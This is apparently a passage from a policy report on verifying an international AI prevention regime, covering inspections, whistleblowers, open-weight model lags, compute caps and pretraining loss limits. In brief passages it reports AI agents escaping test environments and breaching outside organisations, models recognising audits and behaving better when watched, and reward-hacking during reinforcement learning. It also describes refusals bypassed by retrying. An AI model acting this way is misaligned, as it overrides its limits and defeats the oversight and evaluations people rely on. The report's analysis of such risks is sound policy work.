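Inspectors may also be unable to use their access rights in practice, so evaluators need to know how long inspectors wait between becoming suspicious of a site and entering it. Iran declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and the IAEA planned to inspect it on 13 June, the day an Israeli and American bombing campaign began. Seventeen months later, inspectors had still not seen the plant, and the agency did not know exactly where it was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly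 concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

Over the same period, the number of inspections worldwide barely changed, even though the agency had lost access to the sites that worried it most. In June 2026, it reported that it was "unable to discharge its safeguards responsibilities" in Iran (ABC News, *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities*, 2026). Its inspectors had visited only one Iranian nuclear facility since February, a power station. Under its own guidelines, the agency should have been verifying Iran's highly enriched uranium every month.

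The average waiting time for inspections has to include visits that haven't happened yet. If inspectors reached nine sites in two days each and have waited 500 days for a tenth, the average is two days for the completed visits but already about 52 days for all ten. AI inspectors would also have less time than nuclear inspectors. Two thousand H100s could finish a banned training run in about two weeks, so an inspector who arrives after a month might find that the chips are gone.

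Evaluators can also count how many open questions inspectors settle. For states with an Additional Protocol, the IAEA tries to reach a "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the country is in peaceful use, including any the state might not have declared. It was still evaluating 60 of 132 such states for 2021 and 61 of 137 for 2024. In 2026 the European Union's diplomatic service, the EEAS, reported that 63 were still under evaluation and 75 had the broader conclusion. The unresolved share has stayed at about 45%. Being under evaluation is not an accusation, and some of these states may just be slow with paperwork, but the agency's steady activity has not reduced the backlog.

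None of these measures gives the detection rate, which determines how much confidence a clean record justifies. The most direct way to estimate it is to plant violations. A treaty body could secretly arrange for cooperating companies to hide some clusters or disguise some training runs, then count how many its own inspectors find. If they find 12 of 20, the estimated rate is 60%, with a 95% interval of roughly 36% to 81%. Scher suggests a related method, undercover operations in which officials pose as customers for an illegal project. It would be useful to publish the share of chip sellers who refuse them and report the approach every year. Planted tests will tend to overstate the detection rate, though, because a friendly company that hides 500 chips for a month is unlikely to put as much effort into hiding them as a government would.

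Whistleblowers can reveal violations that inspectors can't detect. Scher takes as a model the American programme for reporting securities fraud, which gives informants 10–30% of the penalties collected and has paid over $2 billion since 2010. The chance of exposure depends heavily on how many people know about a project. If each of them has a 1% chance of reporting it each year, a project with 500 people has a 99% chance of exposure within the year, and one with 20 people has an 18% chance. As AI systems take over more of the research, a covert project will need fewer people, so evaluators should expect fewer reports even if cheating stays the same.

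The number of reports is hard to interpret on its own. A drop from 200 tips one year to 20 the next may mean that the authority has deterred violations or that it has discouraged informants. Anonymous surveys could help distinguish the two by asking researchers whether they know how to report a violation and would feel safe doing so.

### When inspectors find more violations

The number of violations that inspectors find is the true number multiplied by the share they detect. If there were 100 violations in the first year of a treaty and inspectors detected 20% of them, they would report 20. If violations fell to 60 in the third year and better methods raised the detection rate to 50%, they would report 30. The published total would have risen by 50% even though violations had fallen by 40%.

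If planted tests gave a good estimate of the detection rate, an evaluator could divide the number of violations found by that rate to estimate the true number. A cheaper method is to set aside some visits each year for sites chosen at random. If inspectors use the same procedures each time, the share of random visits that turn up a violation can be compared from year to year, at least for declared sites. Visits prompted by tips should be reported separately, because inspectors who get better at choosing targets will find more violations per visit even if compliance hasn't changed.

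The seriousness of the findings also matters. Forty data centres that filed their chip inventories late are a smaller problem than one that ran a disguised training job, and late filings will probably be much more common than disguised training jobs in a regime's early years.

### How inspecting AI would differ

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checks on declared and undeclared computing. For declared uses, inspectors must confirm that a company produced its models in the way it claims and that those models meet the rules. For undeclared uses, they must account for all the computing at known data centres and establish that there are no hidden ones. A regime could do very well at checking declared uses and still miss undeclared ones, as nuclear inspectors missed Iraq's secret weapons programme before 1991, so evaluators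 should publish separate results for each.

One proposal has six layers of verification. One layer would use security features built into AI chips. Two more would use external devices to intercept the data that chips exchange or to measure things like power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. These three could start with little preparation, but a determined cheater could probably get around the technical layers until researchers solve several open problems.

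Baker and colleagues describe the six layers as largely independent. If they were fully independent and each had a 50% chance of catching a violation, together they would have a 98% chance. But the layers that rely on people seem likely to fail together, because a small, loyal team would produce few whistleblowers, reveal little in interviews and leave intelligence agencies with few people to recruit. The proposal also concerns projects that use thousands of chips for several months, while a run that breaks the MIRI draft's limit could be much smaller.

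Experts disagree sharply about how hard it would be to build hardware-based verification that rival states could rely on. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

MIRI is more optimistic about finding hidden chips. In a post on covert projects, a member of its governance team guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring under MIRI's draft treaty, and thinks this is probably too few to be a major concern. Those chips could complete between about 10 and 530 runs of 10^24 FLOP a month. One such run would fall far short of producing superintelligence, since developers have already made larger models, but a regime that missed that many chips couldn't claim to enforce its own limit.

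#### Restrictions on research

A ban on certain kinds of AI research would be harder to inspect than a limit on chips. About half of the algorithmic innovations that Barnett studied took less computing power than eight H100s provide, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. Under the MIRI draft, anyone could keep 16 H100s without monitoring.

Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance, including eight aimed at covert projects and twelve at organisations that have declared themselves. Software that reads a company's code and flags banned research without showing the code to inspectors is among the most promising for declared organisations. Another option is to station auditors permanently inside the companies, as the United States has done with safety inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978. Scher also sees value in reviewing the code for training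 runs on monitored chips. A covert team might invent a better algorithm on a few hidden chips, but it would risk discovery when it tried the algorithm at scale on a monitored cluster.

Inspectors could also test models. If research and computing power are both frozen, models shouldn't improve, so an unexplained gain would be a reason to investigate. Scher cautions that such tests can't prove a violation, partly because models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them.

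The small number of people involved would help. The MIRI post guesses that if the 500 most important researchers stopped work, algorithms would improve at perhaps a third of their present rate. Scher guesses that making the research illegal would cut total effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. Neither figure is based on data, and both matter less if AI systems do the research. A covert project would then need only chips and a capable model, which is why Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem. Scher also warns that governments could misuse these tools for political repression, and search warrants or monitoring software on researchers' laptops clearly could be used that way.

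#### Secrets and salaries

Nuclear inspectors learned to work around secrets by accepting escorts and letting hosts cover warheads during counts. AI companies have more to lose from a brief look, because a thief can copy an algorithm or a set of model weights. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) argues that technical progress can make this problem worse. Better analysis lets inspectors learn more from the same data, both about compliance and about everything else, so the host has a reason to hand over less.

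Inspectors would also have to judge a technology with many legitimate uses. The same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so finding them does not show their purpose the way finding sarin in a warehouse would. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, so the inspection manual would need constant revision.

People qualified to inspect AI companies are expensive to hire. Inspectors at the IAEA and OPCW earn between $80,000 and $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn between $500,000 and $3 million. The OPCW also loses expertise because it limits its staff to seven years. Governments could match industry pay for AI inspectors if they wanted to. A hundred inspectors at $1 million each would cost $100 million a year, about what the nuclear test ban organisation budgeted for verification in 2020. Evaluators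 should record how many posts are vacant and how many inspectors leave to join companies they used to inspect.

### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the treaty would need inspections of suspicious sites. Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could live with, weighed against how much spying it would tolerate. Daley points out that neither came from a technical expert. The two governments never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

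Calculation alone couldn't settle how many inspections were enough. Suppose instruments recorded 50 ambiguous tremors a year and one was a secret nuclear test. Inspecting three of the tremors at random would find the test 6% of the time, and inspecting seven would find it 14% of the time. If analysts could narrow the suspects to ten, the chances would rise to 30% and 70%. A government would still have to judge whether a 70% chance of catching a cheat is enough, or whether even a 6% chance would deter one.

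The same choice would arise over AI. Someone who believes that a single hidden project could cause human extinction may want the remaining chance that one exists to be below 0.1%. In the earlier example, that would take about eight years of clean inspections at a 50% detection rate. A government that wants only early warning of a rival's progress might accept 10%. If governments set the figure before inspections begin, they will find it harder to decide afterwards that whatever doubt is left is acceptable.

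### Inspection powers in December 2026

The European Union has come closest to having a legal power to inspect frontier AI. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on developers of the most powerful models, who must assess and reduce the risks their models pose. If the Commission suspects a developer has broken these rules, it can open an investigation and impose a fine of up to 3% of annual sales.

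The AI Office's first test concerns two incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations during testing. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Bloomberg, says that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. The Commission says only that it has requested information and is assessing the replies.

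This is slow, measured by the time from suspicion to access. OpenAI disclosed its incident in July, so a formal investigation would begin at least five months later, though the AI Office had no enforcement powers for the first few weeks of that period. Both companies disclosed the incidents themselves, so the cases provide little evidence about whether the office could discover one that a company wanted to hide.

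The office may not have the authority it needs either. The AI Act exempts research, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers both incidents because they happened during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk. The outcome matters because any prevention regime would have to inspect models while companies are still developing them.

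Elsewhere, access depends mostly on consent. Government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute test models largely by agreement with the developers, and Baker and colleagues suggest using such partnerships to pilot verification methods. Outside evaluators have also begun to work inside companies. METR did so at Anthropic, which decided what evidence could be published. Recording each request for access, its date, the reply and anything the company withheld would show whether these arrangements are turning into inspections.

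## Limits on open-weight models

Inspectors can examine a model only while they can find someone who controls it, and copies of an open-weight model can be on private machines anywhere. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the developer of such a model can no longer monitor for misuse, repair safeguards, ban users or withdraw the model. The evidence on this indicator comes from tests of published models and from national rules, some of which are still in draft.

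### Why published weights matter to prevention

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but a user who has the weights can often train the refusals away. When the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a hacking task, AISI's testers got past the refusal without retraining the model, by trying again a few times. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found that the safeguards on GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, didn't stop it from helping to develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the safeguards on American models did.

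People can also build on published weights without a large training run of their own. In August 2026 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a stronger model on the same base as GLM-5.2, and said that "every gain comes from post-training", according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Z.ai was working on its own model, but any skilled team that had downloaded GLM-5.2 could have tried something similar. Sixteen unmonitored H100s running at 40% of their rated speed would reach the MIRI draft's post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP in about six months, and their owner could then exceed it undetected. Such a small cluster would struggle with the very largest models because its memory is limited.

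The capability available to the public never falls. If the best downloadable model scores 150 on some index when a treaty takes effect, the top score will stay at 150 or rise, and it may rise even if nobody publishes another model. A regime that began in 2028 would inherit everything developers had published by then.

An evaluator needs both a legal and a measured indicator. The legal indicator is how many states restrict the release of model weights, above what level and with what exceptions. The measured indicator is how capable the best downloadable model is after testers have removed its safeguards and given it the best post-training they can. As with treaty membership, bans in states with no AI developers would raise the legal indicator without changing the measured one.

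### How far open models trail closed ones

The open-weight lag is the number of months between a capability first appearing in a closed model and first appearing in an open one. Epoch AI has measured it several times, most recently in the studies collected in *Open-weight models*. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates it from a commercial index of model performance. CAISI named the closed models that GLM-5.2 resembled, and the table gives the number of months between their releases and GLM-5.2's.

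| Estimate | What it covers | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability, average since January 2023 | 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability, average since January 2026 | 4 |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | General capability, GLM-5.2 | 3.4 |
| CAISI | General capability, GLM-5.2 | About 6 |
| CAISI | Cyber capability, GLM-5.2 | About 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber capability, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 |
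| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber capability, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |

Some of the spread comes from how strictly each group defines catching up. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open model available and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not clearly better. Because test scores are noisy, it recalculated them many times from random samples of the results and counted the open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. This generous rule gives a lag of four months. If the open model must have the higher score outright, the lag is six months.

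How far open-weight models appear to lag behind closed ones also depends on the type of test. AISI gave models 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and GLM-5.2 did about as well as a closed model released four months earlier. AISI also ran simulated attacks on a corporate network, including one with 32 steps that it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 got only as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind.

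Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones have biases in both directions. Epoch AI warns that its figure may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and because companies don't always release their best closed models. *How far behind are open models?* describes a bias that could make the lag look too long, because the first model to cross a threshold has often had a lucky result and testers usually run more closed models than open ones. AISI probably underestimated the open models slightly, since it made no special effort to get their best performance. To avoid surprises, a regime should plan around the low estimates of the lag.

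An open-weight model can also be only a few months behind closed models and still be much less capable than the best of them. yaroslavvb found that GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching a closed model 3.4 months older, while the best closed model at the time scored 60.

### The deadline for restricting release

If closed models reach a prohibited level at date *T*, and open models trail by *L* months, the regime has until *T* + *L* to restrict release. For example, if a closed model reaches the level on 1 January 2028 and the lag is six months, the restriction has to be in force by 1 July. If evaluators take a month to confirm the result and legislators then take five months to act, the law takes effect just in time. If the lag is four months, the law takes effect two months after the weights are released. It would be much safer for governments to pass the rule beforehand and have a test result trigger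 it.

The deadline moves if the lag is changing. Most estimates look backward, comparing today's best open model with older closed ones. Suppose the lag is *L* at date *T* and then shrinks by *s* months every month. Open models reach the prohibited level after

*L* ÷ (1 + *s*) months

AISI estimated the cyber lag at 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025, and at 4 to 7 months in mid-2026. The midpoint fell from 8 to 5.5 months in a little over a year, so the lag shrank by about 0.2 months per month (*s* ≈ 0.2). At that rate, a six-month lag gives only five months of warning, which moves the deadline from 1 July to 1 June.

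Extending such a trend far into the future is unreliable. Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) drew a line through the results of one benchmark and projected that the lag would reach zero on that date, but cautioned that a single benchmark gives an incomplete picture. Seven weeks before the date, Epoch AI still measured a lag of 6–7 months in cyber capabilities. The general lag in Epoch AI's studies rose from three months to four.

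Distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one, could suddenly shorten open models' lag behind closed ones. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic described industrial-scale attempts to distil its Claude models in October 2026, and responded by restricting users' ability to edit conversation histories, among other measures. Suppose distillation lets an open developer catch up three months after it gets access to a closed model. If the closed model's developer offers it to customers on 1 January, the open developer catches up on 1 April. If the company keeps the model internal until September, copying through the public service can't begin until then. An evaluator should therefore record both when a company first built a model and when it released it.

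A successful halt would probably reduce the lag between open and closed models to zero, because closed models would stop improving and open models would catch up. An evaluator who watched only the lag would wrongly conclude that the halt had failed. The distance between the best open model and the prohibited level is a better indicator of whether the public is getting closer to having a dangerous model.

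### National rules in December 2026

Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models, so China's rules matter most for the measured indicator. On 16 October 2026 the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Rong (2026), in the Chinese magazine *Nanfengchuang*, reports that the draft would restrict the core technology of a large model that meets any one of these conditions:

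- it took at least 10^26 FLOP to train;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks among the ten most capable in the world.

The exceptions remove most of the effect on open releases. China's commerce ministry says the controls would not cover technology already public through open-source release or academic papers. Access through apps, websites and programming interfaces isn't covered either. New open-source releases would get automatic licences, more or less on request. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that public consultation closed on 15 November and that exporters must register transfers in advance until a final list takes effect. Exporters decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list. The developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open releases by 22 October, according to a state-affiliated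 account cited in *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026).

Rong gives the examples of Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, which both exceed 2 trillion parameters. Kimi K3's published version would be exempt from the controls because it is already public, but ERNIE 5.0 would not be, because it is closed. The draft would therefore control ERNIE 5.0 more tightly, even though Baidu can still withdraw it and nobody can withdraw the published version of Kimi K3. This makes sense if the aim is to stop foreign companies acquiring Chinese technology, but it does little to keep capability out of public hands. The top-ten condition has a similar weakness, because a model would stop meeting it once ten better ones existed, even if it were just as dangerous as before.

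The draft also bans some technology outright. *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026) lists models trained on sensitive national data, agents designed for defence or critical infrastructure, and technology for generating malicious code. A strict reading of the malicious-code ban might one day block an open release.

Beijing may go further in restricting open-weight models. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes an emerging policy under which developers could release basic models freely, would need a security review for frontier models, and would have to keep the most sensitive ones inside China. But Cheung and Wang also see strategic reasons for openness, which helps China compensate for its shortage of computing power. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026)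 thinks the government hasn't decided how to balance control and openness.

The United States has no general restriction on publishing weights. A January 2025 export rule covered some model weights, but the government abandoned it that May (*The Open Weight Paradox*). In July 2026, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that Washington seemed certain to put some Chinese AI companies on the Entity List, which bars American firms from supplying listed organisations without a licence. Zhou reports that it had not done so by mid-October, and instead describes technical defences against distillation and limits on government purchases. The White House's voluntary reviews of frontier models reportedly leave out open ones (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*).

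Any American licensing scheme would also face a constitutional challenge. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech and recommends building in free-speech protections regardless. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still help after weights are published, but only if applied at the right chokepoints.

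The European Union allows open releases. Its AI Act excuses developers of open-source models from some paperwork unless the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate models below that threshold. The presumption misses some capable models. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3.2, an open model from December 2025, took 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP to train, a fifth as much as the original GPT-4, yet it scores 146 on Epoch AI's capability index, against 126 for GPT-4. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which compares the rules in the EU, the United States, China and Britain, found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when a developer should publish an advanced model.

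Counting the releases each government has refused, delayed or made conditional on changes would be more useful than counting the countries with rules. The second method might class China as restrictive and the United States as permissive, although developers can publish open-weight models in both.

### The dispute over restricting release

A regulator that restricts open weights gives up their benefits. Researchers need them for some kinds of safety work, including part of AISI's own. Organisations can run an open model privately, without sending data to its maker or having the maker change it while they are using it. Open models are also cheap. AISI paid $15.17 a task for the closed Claude Opus 4.6 and estimated $6.12 for the open GLM-5.2, on tasks that both models solved every time. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* argues that banning Chinese models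 would weaken the incentive to innovate and invite retaliation.

The security argument is the most contested. An industry letter published by Microsoft (2026) accepts that modified copies are hard to trace or reverse, but argues that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agent broke in. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. The lag before the same capability is available without safeguards gives hospitals valuable time to fix their systems.

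Restriction also concentrates power in the companies that keep their weights private. This concern is strong under pacing, where a few companies would own models that the public couldn't have. It is weaker under a halt that works, because nobody would have the prohibited model. Even then, a government might set the threshold low enough to protect incumbents from cheaper rivals.

Restricting open weights could speed up the frontier development that a prevention regime is meant to slow. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, calls open models "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in frontier development. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) disputes this, saying that Ball misunderstands how markets create value. If Ball is right, a ban on open releases could increase frontier investment, so an evaluator should track that investment after any ban.

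Much of the opposition to limits concerns broad bans. Anthropic and Nvidia both oppose blanket bans, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). *Beyond the Binary* proposes tiers, with openness depending on a risk assessment and demonstrated safety. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the United States to develop safer open models. A limit that applied only above a dangerous level of capability would preserve most of the benefits of open models, because researchers and small companies could keep using every model below it. The case for such a limit is good if someone can test for that level before publication. Releasing a dangerous model would be irreversible, while a developer who waited too long could still publish later.

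### When developers publish less

A fall in open releases can look like compliance when its cause is commercial. Atlantic Council notes that Alibaba had kept its flagship Max models closed, yet Rong describes an open version of Qwen3.8-Max. Alibaba could just as easily close the next one. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* says it is uncertain whether the business models behind Chinese open releases are viable in the long term. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that Chinese open-weight developers will have trouble raising money, possibly before the end of 2026, and that this will affect capability three to nine months later. If a treaty took effect in January 2027 and open models stalled that summer, observers might credit the treaty for a slowdown caused by a lack of funding.

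An evaluator can investigate the missing releases one by one. Suppose developers published twelve models above some level in the year before a treaty and three in the year after. Four of the nine missing releases are missing because the developers sold their new models only as a service, and two because the developers ran out of money. The regime accounts for the other three, since two developers cancelled their training runs because of the treaty and one was refused a licence.

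The four companies that stopped releasing their model weights are the most important to monitor. If their paid services keep improving, they are still developing models out of public view. The closure still has some value for prevention, because inspectors can examine those models and their owners can withdraw them. But the weights could appear online as soon as a company changes its strategy or someone steals them.

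## The pace of AI capability under a limit

A prevention regime is meant to hold back what AI models can do, and companies that stop publishing their weights may still be building stronger models. How fast the best AI systems improve is therefore the closest thing to a direct measure of the regime's outcome. No government limits capability yet, so the evidence comes from proposals and from what companies and outside evaluators have published about unrestricted development, most of it in November and December 2026.

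### How a fixed compute cap wears out

Because algorithms improve, a fixed cap on FLOP permits more capability every year. Analysts describe this with effective compute, which multiplies the actual compute by the gain in efficiency since a reference date. If *C* is the cap and *g* is the factor by which efficiency improves each year, then after *t* years

effective compute = *C* × *g*^*t*

Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), estimate *g* at about six, twice the historical rate that Scher and colleagues cite. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, a run of 10^24 FLOP, the largest that the MIRI draft allows, would achieve as much three years from now as a run of about 2 × 10^26 FLOP does today.

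Suppose the capability that a regime is meant to prevent would take *M* times the compute cap at today's efficiency. If efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, the capability will be achievable within the cap after ln(*M*) ÷ ln(*g*) years.

| Margin above the cap | *g* = 6 | *g* = 3 | *g* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.3 years | 2.1 years | 5.7 years |
| 100-fold | 2.6 years | 4.2 years | 11 years |
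| 1,000-fold | 3.9 years | 6.3 years | 17 years |

Lowering the cap tenfold makes it last only 1.3 years longer if efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year. Slowing that improvement to 1.5-fold a year makes any margin last more than four times as long, so how long the cap lasts depends mostly on the restrictions on research. MIRI guesses that algorithms would improve at a third of their present rate without the 500 most important researchers. That would lower *g* from 6 to about 1.8, and a hundredfold margin would then last nearly eight years.

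The authority could instead lower the cap every year to match. At sixfold a year, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall below 5 × 10^21 after three years. The MIRI draft requires no permission for runs of that size, and four or five H100s could finish one in a month, so the authority would have no way to detect the runs it was banning.

Existing laws already have this problem. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use a threshold of 10^26 FLOP to decide which models count as frontier models. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Anthropic's disclosures, the company's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year used less compute than that, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan, the chief science officer, attributes this to fast progress in algorithms and thinks a developer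 could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single run. Anthropic has asked since June for a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which would restore about 16 months of margin if progress is sixfold a year.

In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that nearly every major AI rule assumed that capability comes from ever larger training runs. Developers were already improving models in other ways, such as letting them reason at length before answering. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need it for experiments, synthetic data and later training. This is a reason to measure all the compute a company uses for research, as well as the size of its largest training run.

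An evaluator can also measure *g* under the regime. If licensed developers needed 10^24 FLOP to reach a certain test score in the treaty's first year and 4 × 10^23 in its second, efficiency rose 2.5-fold. The rate might fall even without a ban on research. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) suggests that many useful algorithms may emerge only at larger scales, so developers limited to 10^24 FLOP would never find them. If so, today's sixfold rate overstates how fast efficiency would rise under a cap.

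### Pretraining loss as a common limit

If a cap on inputs becomes less effective over time, a regime could instead limit what those inputs produce. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) reported the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models back to GPT-3.5 and argued that developers should base shared limits on that measure.

To calculate the loss, an evaluator gives the model text it has not seen before. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the evaluator records the probability of the actual next token. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities. OpenAI tests its models on a fixed sample of its own code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).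 With natural logarithms, these losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37% and 40% for the correct token. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss of 0.761 corresponds to 47%.

These small differences appear to matter, since Pachocki writes that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. He expects further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70, where the typical probability is about 50%, but says he doesn't know what they will be. He therefore proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would commit not to cross the first limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Monitoring currently means reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, and his example of a milestone is a successor to this method.

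Loss has advantages for this purpose because it condenses many abilities into one number and, unlike ordinary tests, has no top score that models soon reach. It could also be a warning sign of abilities that nobody has thought to test. A company can measure it before reinforcement learning starts, so a limit could apply before that riskier stage.

How fast loss is declining is the least settled part of the evidence. Cotra and Denain estimate that the decline accelerated about sevenfold in early 2026. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR now gives a range of four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted. OpenAI's strongest unreleased model had a loss of 0.732 in November. At the faster rate in Cotra and Denain's fit, 0.156 a year, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in two and a half months and 0.68 in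 four. At the earlier rate of 0.022 a year, it would take a year and a half to reach 0.70.

Part of the break could be an artefact, a concern that *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes to the philosopher Toby Ord. OpenAI admits that its sample of unseen text is small. It also changed how its models divide text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may have affected the early figures. Mowshowitz doubts that the whole pattern is an artefact. The token change also came two years before the break, so it could distort the flat part of the curve but can't easily explain the fall.

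### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan answered Pachocki on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's loss figures and three objections to using loss as a limit. The first is that reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable while hardly changing its loss. The scores in the table come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
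|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. Likewise, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279 on Anthropic's own test text, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

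This objection is decisive against a limit on loss alone. Loss still has some use as a measure, since the large drop from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra came with a gain of 27 points. Pachocki also mentions "other measurements" in his proposal, and he names advances outside pretraining as one of the proposal's weaknesses.

Kaplan's second objection is that a company could make its loss look worse with almost no downside. It could change how it ends pretraining, or train the model partly on a goal other than predicting the next token, and recover the lost ability through reinforcement learning. Customers wouldn't complain, because they don't choose models for their low loss. To lower its score on a broad set of tests, though, the company would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results, which an auditor would be more likely to notice.

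Kaplan's third objection is that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards smaller base models and more intense reinforcement learning, which he considers more dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a mistake in one environment's rewards can teach a model to cheat for higher scores. Kaplan also compares four models that went through the same round of later training. Automated audits gave the smallest, Haiku 5.5, a misbehaviour score of 3.19, and the scores fell with each larger model to 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

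Four models from one company are weak evidence, as Kaplan accepts. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely of the four to recognise a test, so it may have behaved better only because it detected the audit. OpenAI worries about the opposite danger, that models with lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts this finding but expects the AI systems that do the monitoring to improve too. Neither company has shown which danger is larger, so a regime that capped only one stage of training would rest on a guess about this.

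### Comparing one company with another

Applying a common limit requires a common scale, which the published losses lack. OpenAI's recent models have losses between 0.7 and 0.8 and Anthropic's between 0.2 and 0.3, but the two companies used different texts. Anthropic also divides text into more tokens per word (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Shorter tokens are easier to predict, so Anthropic's loss per token is lower even when its models are no better.

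Suppose two companies test their models on the same hundred words. The first divides them into 130 tokens and reports a loss of 0.90 per token, for a total of 117. The second divides them into 180 tokens and reports 0.65 per token, also for a total of 117. Both models predict the passage equally well, but a rule against losses below 0.70 per token would prohibit only the second. Dividing the total by the number of letters instead of tokens solves the problem, and OpenAI staff have said this adjustment isn't hard.

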